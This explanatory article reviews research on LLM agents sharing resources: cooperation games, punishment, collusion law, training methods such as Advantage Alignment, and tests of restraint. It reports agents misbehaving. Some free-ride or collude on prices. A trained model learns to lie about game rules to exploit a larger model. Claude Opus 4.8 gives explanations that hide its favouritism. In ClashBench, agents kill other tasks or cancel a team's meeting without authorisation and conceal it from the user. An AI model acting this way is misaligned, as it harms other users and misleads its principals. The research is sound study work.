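The table gives average payoffs across the four games, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the models that earned more became more common.

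| Remedy | All six models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition recovered 77% of the possible gain in the two-player prisoner's dilemma but only a third in the three-player public goods game, where a player can't punish one partner without also hurting the other. Contracts recovered 88% in the public goods game.

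Cooperation also fell sharply when partners changed. The models had each new partner's record, but they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. Giving them more history tended to make things worse. This is discouraging for public services, where an agent mostly meets strangers.

Reid and colleagues expect selection for payoff to eliminate restraint. In a simulation without any remedy, it did, and the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, died out. With repetition, a mediator or a contract, selection brought cooperation close to 100% because models that defected earned less. However, the simulation included only six general-purpose models, and none had been built to exploit the others.

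Contracts can also leave an agent worse off. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice. Before signing, an agent should calculate what it would owe in each possible outcome, which ordinary code can do.

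The two most effective remedies need somebody to carry them out. CoopEval recorded every action correctly and transferred every payment automatically. On a rate-limited service, the operator would have to measure each user's requests and collect the money. Reid and colleagues are therefore right that a large group of anonymous users needs enforced limits. But the users can write many of the rules themselves, and once a rule limits what greedy agents can gain, the others lose less by holding back.

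### Paying to punish free-riders

One feature Ostrom found in lasting commons is penalties that start small. But imposing them takes effort, and each user would rather leave it to someone else, so punishment is itself a social dilemma.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would spend their own resources to sanction others. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in the group's pot. The pot grew by 60% and the members shared it equally. In the group with sanctions, each agent had another 20 tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away.

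Each member of that group would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, an agent is free-riding in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with a similar design.

| | Average contribution | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
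| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last four are reasoning models. They often free-rode, while the non-reasoning models never did, but o3-mini on its medium setting kept contributing about half its tokens. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could also afford only one run each of o1-preview and of o3-mini on its high setting. All the models preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people did the opposite.

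*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies. In a single-round public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials and o1 in 20. With reasoning, cooperation fell from 100 to 2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 23 to 0 for DeepSeek's models, but only from 99 to 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test on GPT-4o alone gives better evidence that reasoning itself reduced cooperation. When the model had to work through 15 steps before deciding, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%.

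Reasoning had a less consistent effect on punishment. When one player wronged another, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less in some games and more in others.

Li and Shirado also tested groups of four agents over ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually cooperated less. Reid and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation, in which one agent gains at the expense of another that keeps showing restraint.

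These models are old, and switching reasoning off probably wouldn't help with current ones. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected in single-round games whether reasoning was on or off.

Giving agents the power to punish each other may not help either. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports an experiment in which the option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of language-model agents. The agents tended to punish higher contributors more, which discourages contributing. Agents also don't seem inclined to set up peer punishment themselves. *Internal vs. External* (2026) describes 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their group should have. They never proposed that members pay to punish one another, only penalties that an overseer or the system itself would impose. That is the better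 design for most shared services anyway, because the operator can see who is responsible and no single user has to take on the burden of enforcement.

### Cooperation over ten rounds

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found much more cooperation. In one of its games, two agents running Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. Each agent gets a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the resource, worth 1, and makes a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but makes 0.9. Over repeated play, the agents moved towards the low bids.

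In the other game, two agents chose how much to produce, and the more they produced in total, the less each unit earned. Both began at 5 and had cut their output to 3.75 by the fifth round, which raised each one's profit from 25 to about 28. Yao and colleagues then forced one agent to produce 5.6, and the other responded by producing 5. When they forced the first agent down to 2.5, the other immediately returned to 3.75.

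The bidding game's design explains much of the difference from the earlier results. Yao and colleagues told each agent in its prompt that lowering bids together would save everyone money. They advised it to signal cooperation with a low bid, match a rival that did the same and punish one that took advantage. The agents knew there would be ten rounds and could see each other's actions. When the researchers told them to consider only the current round, the agents went back to selfish play. Li and Shirado's agents got no such advice and knew only that future interactions were uncertain.

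The study therefore shows that a capable model can carry out a cooperative strategy when somebody suggests it, but not that it would choose one by default. Advice isn't always necessary, because the models in CoopEval cooperated fairly well with a fixed partner under purely selfish instructions. In both studies, though, the agents could see what their partners did. When Yao and colleagues showed larger groups only the total of everyone's actions, the agents behaved erratically and cooperation failed, and a user of a busy public service usually sees even less than the total.

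### When a rival takes too much

An agent needs a response to a greedy rival that doesn't leave it open to exploitation or start a fight. Suppose two agents each have 50 places on a computing cluster. One has been lending the other 20 idle places on the understanding that they come back on request. At noon it asks for them, but the rival returns only 10 and keeps the rest for another hour. The agent can respond in these steps:

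1. **Check for error.** Confirm that the request arrived, that the count is right and that the owner hasn't given the rival a larger allowance. A job that was slow to stop, or several users behind one address, can look like greed.
2. **Signal.** Tell the rival what was agreed and what happened, and ask for the places back. The rival may have a fault that its principal doesn't know about.
3. **Reduce cooperation in proportion.** Next time, lend 10 places instead of 20. The agent should withdraw favours from the rival without exceeding its own fair share, because that would also hurt users who did nothing wrong.
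4. **Report to the resource's owner.** If the overuse continues, send the owner the times and amounts, without exaggeration. The owner can check them against its own records and impose a penalty.
5. **Tell the principal.** Explain how much later the job will finish and what the options are, such as paying for more capacity.
6. **Return to cooperation.** Once the rival gives places back on time, lend it 20 again, without waiting until it has made up for every lost hour.

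The small first response matters because agents can mistakenly accuse each other of cheating. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance in each round of wrongly concluding that its partner cheated. If it stops cooperating for good the first time this happens, there is a 64% chance that cooperation will end by mistake within 20 rounds. For this reason, *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) recommends penalties that start as warnings and grow with repeated offences.

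On an anonymous service, the agent can't signal to the rival or withdraw anything from the rival alone. It should keep following its own pacing rules, report what it sees to the operator and tell its principal about the delay.

The agent should never sabotage the rival, for example by flooding its servers, feeding it false data or reserving places just to keep it out. The agent may have blamed the wrong party, and even if it hasn't, sabotage harms the rival's principal, who may not know about the overuse. Sabotage also uses up capacity that other people need and usually breaks the resource owner's rules, and possibly the law. The rival may also retaliate. In the game that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used, if two agents each spend 10 tokens punishing the other, each loses 40 tokens, which is all an agent earns in a round when nobody contributes. Software agents could go through many such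 rounds before a person noticed.

### When restraint is collusion

Agreements to hold back can hurt others. In Yao and colleagues' production game, the two agents cut their combined output from 10 to 7.5. That might save fish if the agents were fishing boats, but if they were the only two bakeries in a town, customers would get a quarter less bread and pay more for it. In the bidding game, the low bids cut what the two agents paid the seller from 1 to 0.2, which would be bid rigging in a real auction. The low bids also saved none of the resource, since each agent still got half.

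Agents can learn to collude without anyone telling them to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs that repeatedly set prices in a simulated market learned to keep them above the competitive level. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), firms run by language models that remembered earlier rounds divided a simulated market between them without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues cite evidence from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms that weren't language models.

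*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that such collusion is harder to sustain when some agents give future profits less weight than others do, so copies of one model with the same settings are probably the greater concern.

In the United States, competitors that agree to fix prices break the law whether or not they use software. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) reports a Justice Department official's warning that firms can't knowingly do with an algorithm what they couldn't do with a simple agreement. The main federal statute, the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, but Hovenkamp points out in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that it doesn't specify who must agree. A deal between two sellers' agents could therefore count, though agents that only learn to follow each other's prices are a harder case.

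Competitors don't break the law just by using the same software. Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* summarises a 2025 appeals court ruling that competing Las Vegas hotels could each license the same pricing program when its recommendations weren't binding. State law can add to the federal rules. Since January 2026, California has expressly banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to fix prices, according to Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026).

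An agent can usually tell acceptable restraint from collusion by asking who would be harmed by it. Agents for two rival shops may agree to spread their downloads from a public registry over the night, because that keeps the registry working for everyone and doesn't harm the shops' customers. They must not agree on prices, on how much to sell or on which customers each will serve. If another seller's agent proposes such an agreement, the agent should refuse, keep setting its terms independently and tell its principal about the offer.

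## Training an agent to show restraint without being exploited

A prompt can advise an agent to cooperate, as in the ten-round bidding game, but whoever writes the next prompt can leave that advice out. A developer who trains the model can try to make restraint its default. The training has to teach the agent to cooperate with agents that cooperate and to stop yielding to those that don't. It will meet some that were never trained to show restraint because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, training restrains only the agents whose developers choose to do it.

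It is easy to make an agent show restraint or avoid exploitation if it doesn't have to do both. In a common version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Over ten rounds against a player that always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns nothing and its rival earns 50. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, loses only the first round and ends with 9 points to the rival's 14. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, while two defectors earn 10 each.

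### Early work with small networks

Sandholm and Crites showed in 1996 that simple learning programs, each pursuing its own reward, tend to end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) puts similar learners in a simulated commons and studies how keeping others out affects the survival of the resource and the inequality between agents.

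One remedy was to change the reward. Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made some agents lose points when they had more than others, and other agents lose points when they had less. The penalty for having more worked best in public goods games. In groups of five agents with this penalty, two regularly cleaned up waste for everybody. The penalty helped because it came immediately, while the damage from selfishness came later, and delaying the penalty removed the benefit. But it worked only when enough of the group had it, which a developer who controls only their own agents may be unable to ensure. The penalty for having less worked better on a commons, even when few agents had it, because those agents punished others for taking too much.

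Another approach, used in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), is to show all the agents harvesting a shared resource the same arbitrary signal, which lets them learn conventions about who harvests when.

In a third line of work, called opponent shaping, an agent considers how its actions will change what the other agent learns. Agents trained with the first such method, LOLA (2018), learned to play tit-for-tat. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) later reduced the idea to a short formula that takes little enough compute to use on language models.

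### Why own-reward training ended in greed

Language models start with an advantage over those small networks, because they have learned from human writing about sharing and fairness. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) tested whether this protects them from the same outcome. The tests used the prisoner's dilemma with neutral action names, a game in which players divide items without talking, and a new game called Trust-and-Split.

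In each round of Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Both agents see the hands and requests before the next round, so an agent can discover a lie and respond to it.

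Each agent wins half the hands on average. The table gives the average points per round if "sharing" means letting the winner have all ten coins and "greedy" means always asking for ten.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 50 | 50 |
| First is greedy, second shares | 52.5 | 25 |
| Both are greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |

Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to higher rewards than usual. Each model played against itself, and each side's reward was its own points. In every game, every model ended up earning about as much as greedy play does. Some Qwen models earned more for a while before their earnings collapsed. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

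The table shows why. Greed earns an agent 2.5 more points whether or not its partner shares, so training makes both agents greedy, and each one's score falls from 50 points to 27.5. Each update is calculated as if the partner's behaviour were fixed, so it leaves out the points an agent loses by teaching its partner to be greedy too. Retaliation could make greed unprofitable, but only if the partner already retaliates.

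Ordinary training may weaken restraint as well. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three stages of seven open model families: the pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. In a common-pool game where they could see up to 40 past rounds, the pretrained models chose restraint 62–68% of the time, depending on the payoffs. The fine-tuned versions did so 27–33% of the time and the final versions 20–26%.

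Longer records of past play also reduced cooperation more after training. Across six games, showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 in the fine-tuned ones and 11 in the final ones. The models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters. A pretrained model that chose at random would show restraint half the time, so part of the difference may be that the trained models were better at following an instruction to earn points. Still, a developer can't assume that training a model to be helpful will also teach it to share.

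### Training on everyone's reward

Rewarding each agent for the total that both earn teaches agents to share, but it also lets greedy agents exploit them. Piche and colleagues' agents, trained this way, shared almost perfectly with each other and earned 49.9 points a round. Against greedy agents they earned 17.5, less than the 25 points an agent would get by sharing every time, while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

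This reward gives an agent no reason to resist a greedy partner. If the partner values the coins at 10 each, letting it have all ten adds 100 to the total, the same as if a fair partner got them. The agents also practised only against partners trained the same way, so they never had to deal with a greedy one. Duque and colleagues had seen the same failure in small networks, which didn't learn to retaliate in a bargaining game when trained on summed rewards.

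### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment makes an agent's concern for its partner depend on how well the agent has been doing. An advantage, in reinforcement learning, is how much better the rewards from one point onwards turned out than expected. If *A*ₜ is the agent's advantage in round *t* and *B*ₜ is its partner's, the method weights the agent's choice in that round by

*w*ₜ = *A*ₜ + *β* × *γ* × *S*ₜ × *B*ₜ

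where *S*ₜ is the sum of *γ*^(*t*−*k*) × *A*ₖ over all earlier rounds *k*. Training makes a choice more likely if *w*ₜ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

- *A*ₜ is the ordinary term. Used alone, it produces the greedy training described above.
- *B*ₜ is positive if the round went well for the partner and negative if it went badly.
- *S*ₜ records how the agent itself has done so far. Because *γ* is slightly below 1, recent rounds count more.
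- *β* sets how much the added term matters.

Suppose *β* is 1 and *γ* is 0.9, and the agent is in round 3. After a good run with advantages of 2 and 1, *S* is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52. After a bad run with advantages of −2 and −1, *S* is −2.52. The agent can now leave some coins to its partner, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, or take them, which has the opposite effect.

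| Choice | Weight from own reward only | Weight after a good run | Weight after a bad run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the coins | −1 | +5.8 | −7.8 |
| Take the coins | +1 | −5.8 | +7.8 |

The agent learns to help its partner after a good run, even when this lowers its own reward, and to take what it can after a bad one. In the prisoner's dilemma, this produces a strategy close to tit-for-tat. If *β* is too small, the agents become greedy, and if it is too large, they can increase the added term by doing badly themselves. Piche and colleagues chose the smallest value that reliably moved training away from greed.

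They also made two changes to keep the training stable. In half the games, the agent played against one of its stored earlier versions instead of its current version, so that it didn't adapt only to its latest habits. They also changed the baseline that defines "better than expected". They ran several games with the same random seed and compared each game's result with the average of the others. The agents got the same hands in each of these games, so differences in luck with the hands cancelled out. If four games from one seed earned an agent 60, 50, 50 and 40 points, the advantage in the best game would be 60 − 46.7 = 13.3.

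The researchers removed one component at a time and trained each version three times. For comparison, the last row shows what greedy agents earn.

| Average points per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing items without talking | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| No earlier versions as opponents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| No shared-seed baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
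| No Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Only the Advantage Alignment term mattered in all three games. The earlier opponents mattered when agents divided items without talking, and the shared seeds mattered in Trust-and-Split.

### How well it met the two requirements

In the main Trust-and-Split experiment, which used eight training runs, agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 41.6 points a round when playing each other. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 and the greedy agents earned 30.0. Two greedy agents earn 27.5 each, so the trained agent lost only 1.3 points a round against a greedy opponent by being willing to cooperate.

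The average of 41.6 combines two different outcomes, because two of the eight runs turned greedy. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. A developer who trains one agent this way has a fair chance of getting a greedy one, but can find out by testing it before release.

Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Greed is harder to recognise and answer when an agent has to judge a partner's message and request together.

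The trained agents also took some advantage of partners that never retaliate. Against agents trained on summed rewards, they earned 44.9 while their partners earned 37.1. When dividing items without talking, they earned 134 while a partner programmed always to cooperate earned 103. This is a serious weakness for shared services, because the other users often can't tell which agent is crowding them and so can't retaliate. An agent that has learned to share only with those who can retaliate may exploit these users.

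The study also tested only two-player games, and its successful agents all came from the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another open model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so the method may still work there. Training also requires the partner's rewards, which a developer has in a simulation but wouldn't have on a public service. Once trained, the agent doesn't need them.

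### What agents learn from their opponents

Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to maximize its own reward against a copy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B that didn't learn. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the much larger one, sometimes by misstating the rules. For instance, when GPT-OSS-120B held rock and the small model held scissors, the small model would claim that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims.

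Training rewarded the small model for coins, not for lying, but false statements got it more coins from this opponent. In self-play, the same kind of training had produced agents that were greedy but honest about their hands. An agent that looks honest in self-play may therefore still learn to deceive when it trains against a partner that believes it.

A single run against GPT-5 nano showed the same pattern after about 150 steps. Both victim models date from 2025 and used low reasoning effort. The strongest current models are unlikely to accept that scissors beat rock, but they may still accept false claims that are harder to check, such as claims about how many requests a job needs.

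Piche and colleagues trained a learner against a fixed agent that had been trained with Advantage Alignment. The learner found no way to exploit that agent and learned to cooperate. A trained agent that retaliates can therefore improve the behaviour of others that are still learning.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to cooperate while rewarding each one only for its own points. The agents, which were small networks, played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma, half against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. They had to work out which opponent they faced from its moves. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or revealed the opponent's identity, the agents ended in mutual defection.

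The proposed explanation has three steps. First, an agent that faces many kinds of opponents learns to adapt during a game. Second, adapting leaves it open to extortion, because an opponent can arrange its moves so that giving in is the agent's best response. Third, when two agents that have learned to extort meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and later training reinforces that cooperation.

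Training an agent to maximize its own reward doesn't always make it greedy, but its opponents have to be varied. Piche and colleagues used a collection of the agent's earlier versions as opponents, which wasn't enough without the Advantage Alignment term, perhaps because versions of one model resemble each other more than random strategies do. It is unknown whether training against the random strategies would have the same effect on a large language model.

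### Moral rewards

A developer can also reward moral behaviour directly. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. The duty-based reward penalised the agent for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, while the utilitarian reward was based on both players' total points.

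The duty-based reward lets the agent defend itself by defecting against a partner that has just defected. The utilitarian reward is the same as the summed reward, and the model trained on it cooperated whatever its opponent did. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier studies that moral training can encourage cooperation but may make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

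Tennant and colleagues also showed that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy it had learned from its own payoffs. What the models learned carried over to four other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that those games were too similar to the training game to show that the morals generalise, and that the training rewarded only the final choice, not the reasoning behind it.

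A different method starts from examples of good choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses formulas from economics to calculate what a purely selfish player and a morally motivated one would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tunes GPT-4o on those answers. The moral player gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does, which is the universalization test in mathematical form. A developer can inspect every example before training, which is harder with rewards, but the weights need checking too. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used above and equal weight on self-interest and universalization, cooperating with a known defector scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and defecting scores 1, so the agent would keep cooperating and being exploited.

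*Pedagogical Games*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, provides the best evidence of wider transfer. In its experiments, training models with moral rewards on purely numerical games cut harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. The training worked with a repeated public goods game but not with a two-player game about reciprocity, and only if the game's complexity suited the model's ability.

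Practice on games can also make agents perform worse. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) found in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* that agents' payoffs in a public goods game with punishment fell by 27.4% after they went through a series of increasingly complex games. In a separate test, letting four players exchange one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3% in a game that rewards acting together. Where possible, letting the agents on a service message each other may help more than a badly chosen course of training.

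None of these studies measured whether moral rewards make an agent take less from a busy service. The public goods result is encouraging because that game has the same incentives, but taking fewer harmful actions in a text environment is very different from choosing a sensible request rate.

### Training on written principles

Written principles, such as those Anthropic trains Claude on, can cover situations that no training game includes. But *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* argues that a published text doesn't show how a model will weigh its principles against payoffs, so someone has to test the model's behaviour.

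The available tests are only indirect. Training on general principles evidently didn't make Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperate in CoopEval's single-round games, where it was told to maximise its own points. Defecting there may even be intended, since an agent should be able to play to win when nobody outside the game gets hurt.

General principles can also fail to limit how much an agent takes. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) gives simulated agents several short sets of rules, one of them based on Anthropic's principles. That set requires an agent to help its team by gathering and sharing resources, never to attack or steal, and to be truthful about where resources are. An agent could obey all three rules and still use up the resources. A developer who relies on principles should add one about shared resources, such as taking no more than a fair share while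 others are waiting, and include worked numerical examples in the training.

### Groups of more than two

Most users share a service with more than one other party, and Duque and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment in such a setting, a commons with seven agents. The agents were small neural networks, not language models. They pick apples from six bushes, and apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent shared the bushes with two greedy agents. The trained copies scored 1.63 on a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0. No other method scored above 0.94, and agents trained on summed rewards scored 0.39. The researchers picked the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

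*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula for larger groups, replacing the partner's advantage with the sum of all the other agents' advantages. In the 64-player public goods game, defecting lowers the other 63 players' total payoff by 1.97, twice what the defector gains, so the formula can still favour cooperation after a run of good results.

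The group version is less attractive after a bad run, because the factor *S*ₜ records only how the agent has done, not who was responsible. If one greedy player spoils the resource, the formula favours choices that hurt all 63 other players. An agent trained this way could learn to punish innocent users of an anonymous service, so the developer should limit its retaliation to withdrawing favours from a partner it can identify.

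### Choices for the developer

The most important choice is what to reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning makes agents better at inferring hidden roles and predicting what others will do, but that its effect on their social behaviour depends on the reward. A selfish reward could therefore make an agent both greedier and better at spotting whom to exploit.

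Summed rewards also don't favour restraint on a rate-limited service. In the overnight job, the service answers the same total number of requests a minute whether the agent takes its fair share or runs at full speed.

A better approach is to reward the agent for finishing its principal's job by the deadline and subtract points for taking more than its fair share while others are waiting. In the overnight job, finishing half an hour sooner would then earn no extra points, so the agent would have no reason to make other people's requests fail. The developer should also subtract points for false statements, which ordinary code can often detect in a simulation because it has access to the true need and deadline. The studies above didn't test this combination, so the developer should expect to adjust the penalties.

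The training opponents should include copies of the agent, earlier versions of it, greedy agents, fair agents and some that train to exploit it. Some should make honest mistakes, so that the agent learns to forgive a single refusal. Others should be unable to retaliate, and the agent should lose points for taking advantage of them, because otherwise it may learn to share only with agents that can retaliate.

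Scarcity needs to vary as well. The models that shared an electricity reserve sustained it until they needed more than it could replenish, so an agent trained only on plentiful resources may never practise restraint. If everything in training is scarce, though, the agent may learn to hold back even when capacity is idle. On the 600-request service, total demand could range from 300 to 1,200 requests a minute and change without warning. The number of users should vary too, and in many runs the agent should see only delays and refusals, as it would on a real service.

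To keep the agent useful, the developer should include training jobs in which no one else is using the service and the agent should work at full speed. In other jobs, a principal who knows the burden on others should ask for more speed within the owner's rules, so that the agent learns to comply. If the agent completes fewer of these jobs after training than before, the training has made it too restrained.

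| Situation | Sign of over-restraint | Sign of greed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity is idle | The agent runs slowly and misses its deadline | It reserves capacity that it doesn't use |
| A partner keeps taking too much | It goes on lending to that partner | It takes more from everyone |
| Others can't see it or retaliate | It gives up its own fair share | It takes more than when they can |
| Its job is about to end | It drops useful work to make room | It speeds up because it has no future stake |
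| Another agent makes a doubtful claim | It gives way without checking | It answers with a false claim of its own |

One agent can fail in both ways: it might yield to a pushy rival and crowd out a quiet one. The failures can also vary between training runs with identical settings, since only two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, so the developer should train several agents and check each one.

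## Testing whether an agent shows restraint

A developer testing a trained agent needs to find out whether it takes too much and, if so, why, because the fix depends on the cause.

### Why did it take too much?

An agent may exceed its fair share because it didn't notice that others were affected, in which case a status page can help. If it noticed but miscalculated how much it could safely take, ordinary code can do the arithmetic. If it knew the safe amount and that others were affected but took more anyway, it needs different instructions or more training.

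An agent can easily fail to notice other agents. *ToolSched* (2026), a paper on agents that share a machine, points out that an agent in a container (an isolated environment on that machine) is by default unaware of agents in other containers.

To find the reason, the tester can run the same job with increasing amounts of information:

1. **Plain.** The agent sees only its own delays and refusals.
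2. **Others shown.** A status page adds that three other users are active and that some of their requests are failing.
3. **Safe rate shown.** The page also says that nobody's requests would fail if this agent sent 200 a minute.

| Plain | Others shown | Safe rate shown | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too much | Fair share | Fair share | It didn't notice |
| Too much | Too much | Fair share | It miscalculated |
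| Too much | Too much | Too much | It took more anyway |

The page should state the safe rate as a fact, because an order to send 200 would only test obedience. The agent might also take any new notice as a hint about what the tester wants, so some runs should include an irrelevant notice of the same length, perhaps about next week's maintenance.

A separate quiz can confirm that an agent miscalculated. Piatti and colleagues gave models 150 generated problems on each of four skills, including calculating a sustainable limit, both when told that everyone takes the same amount and when they had to guess what the others would take. A tester could similarly ask an agent to calculate the fair share under many different loads. Showing the agent a running total may not be enough, since *R³-Bench* (2026) finds that models struggle to divide a fixed budget among several problems even when they can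 see the budget.

Asking an agent for its reasons is less reliable than observing its behavior. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models share resources with other agents. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 gave more to agents labelled as Claude, but its explanations rarely mentioned this. It usually said that sharing with those agents was efficient, and that it kept resources from other models to focus on its own task.

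### ClashBench and realistic tools

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *ClashBench* that agents often knowingly take a resource that another task holds. They built 268 conflicts in which a running task already holds something the agent needs, such as a graphics processor, a file lock or a meeting room. The agent can stop that task, but nobody has authorised it to. They tested 17 models through three coding tools, and a script checked separately whether the agent's task succeeded and whether the other task was still healthy.

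In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other one failed. The rate ranged from 25.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 61.2% for Qwen3.8-Max, both running in Claude Code. In one run, Qwen3.8-Max had to book a room for an eight-person client meeting. It cancelled another team's recurring meeting to get the room and told the user only that the client meeting was booked.

The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs, and they deliberately interfered in 68.5% of those. They interfered in 36.1% of the runs where they didn't explicitly recognise it. Failure to notice the conflict therefore can't explain most of the interference. The difference in rates doesn't necessarily mean that recognising a conflict makes agents more aggressive, since an agent usually has to find the other task before it can stop that task.

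Xie and colleagues describe ClashBench as a stress test, not an estimate of how often this happens in real use. Most of its conflicts are harsher than crowding on a rate-limited service. In the category where heavy use mainly slows the other task, only 13.9% of runs ended with the agent succeeding and the other task failing its check. That figure excludes slowdowns too small to fail the check, so a test of restraint needs to measure delay as well.

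### A sandbox with a deadline

The sandbox should give the agent a real job in which restraint is one of many things it has to handle. Suppose a coding agent has 90 minutes to check the licences of 12,000 software packages, flag any problems and send its principal a report. Each check takes one request to a catalogue that answers 600 requests a minute. The agent writes the code that sends the requests, so it chooses how fast to send them.

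Three simulated users need 50, 150 and 200 requests a minute for their jobs, which makes the agent's max-min share 200 a minute. The catalogue's documentation sets a quota of 400 a minute per account, but nothing enforces it. When the catalogue is overloaded, requests fail at random, and everyone resends the failed ones without raising their overall request rate.

| The agent sends | It finishes after | Each other user falls behind by |
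|---|---|---|
| 200 a minute, its fair share | 60 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 400 a minute, the quota | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 800 a minute, twice the quota | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |

The agent can finish half an hour early at its fair share, so it has no good reason to go faster. Setting the quota above the fair share lets the developer distinguish an agent that breaks a rule from one that follows the rules but still crowds others. Before testing any agent, the developer should run simple scripts at these three rates to confirm that the sandbox produces these results. Xie and colleagues similarly kept a conflict only if the task worked when the resource was free, had problems when another task held it, and worked again once it was released.

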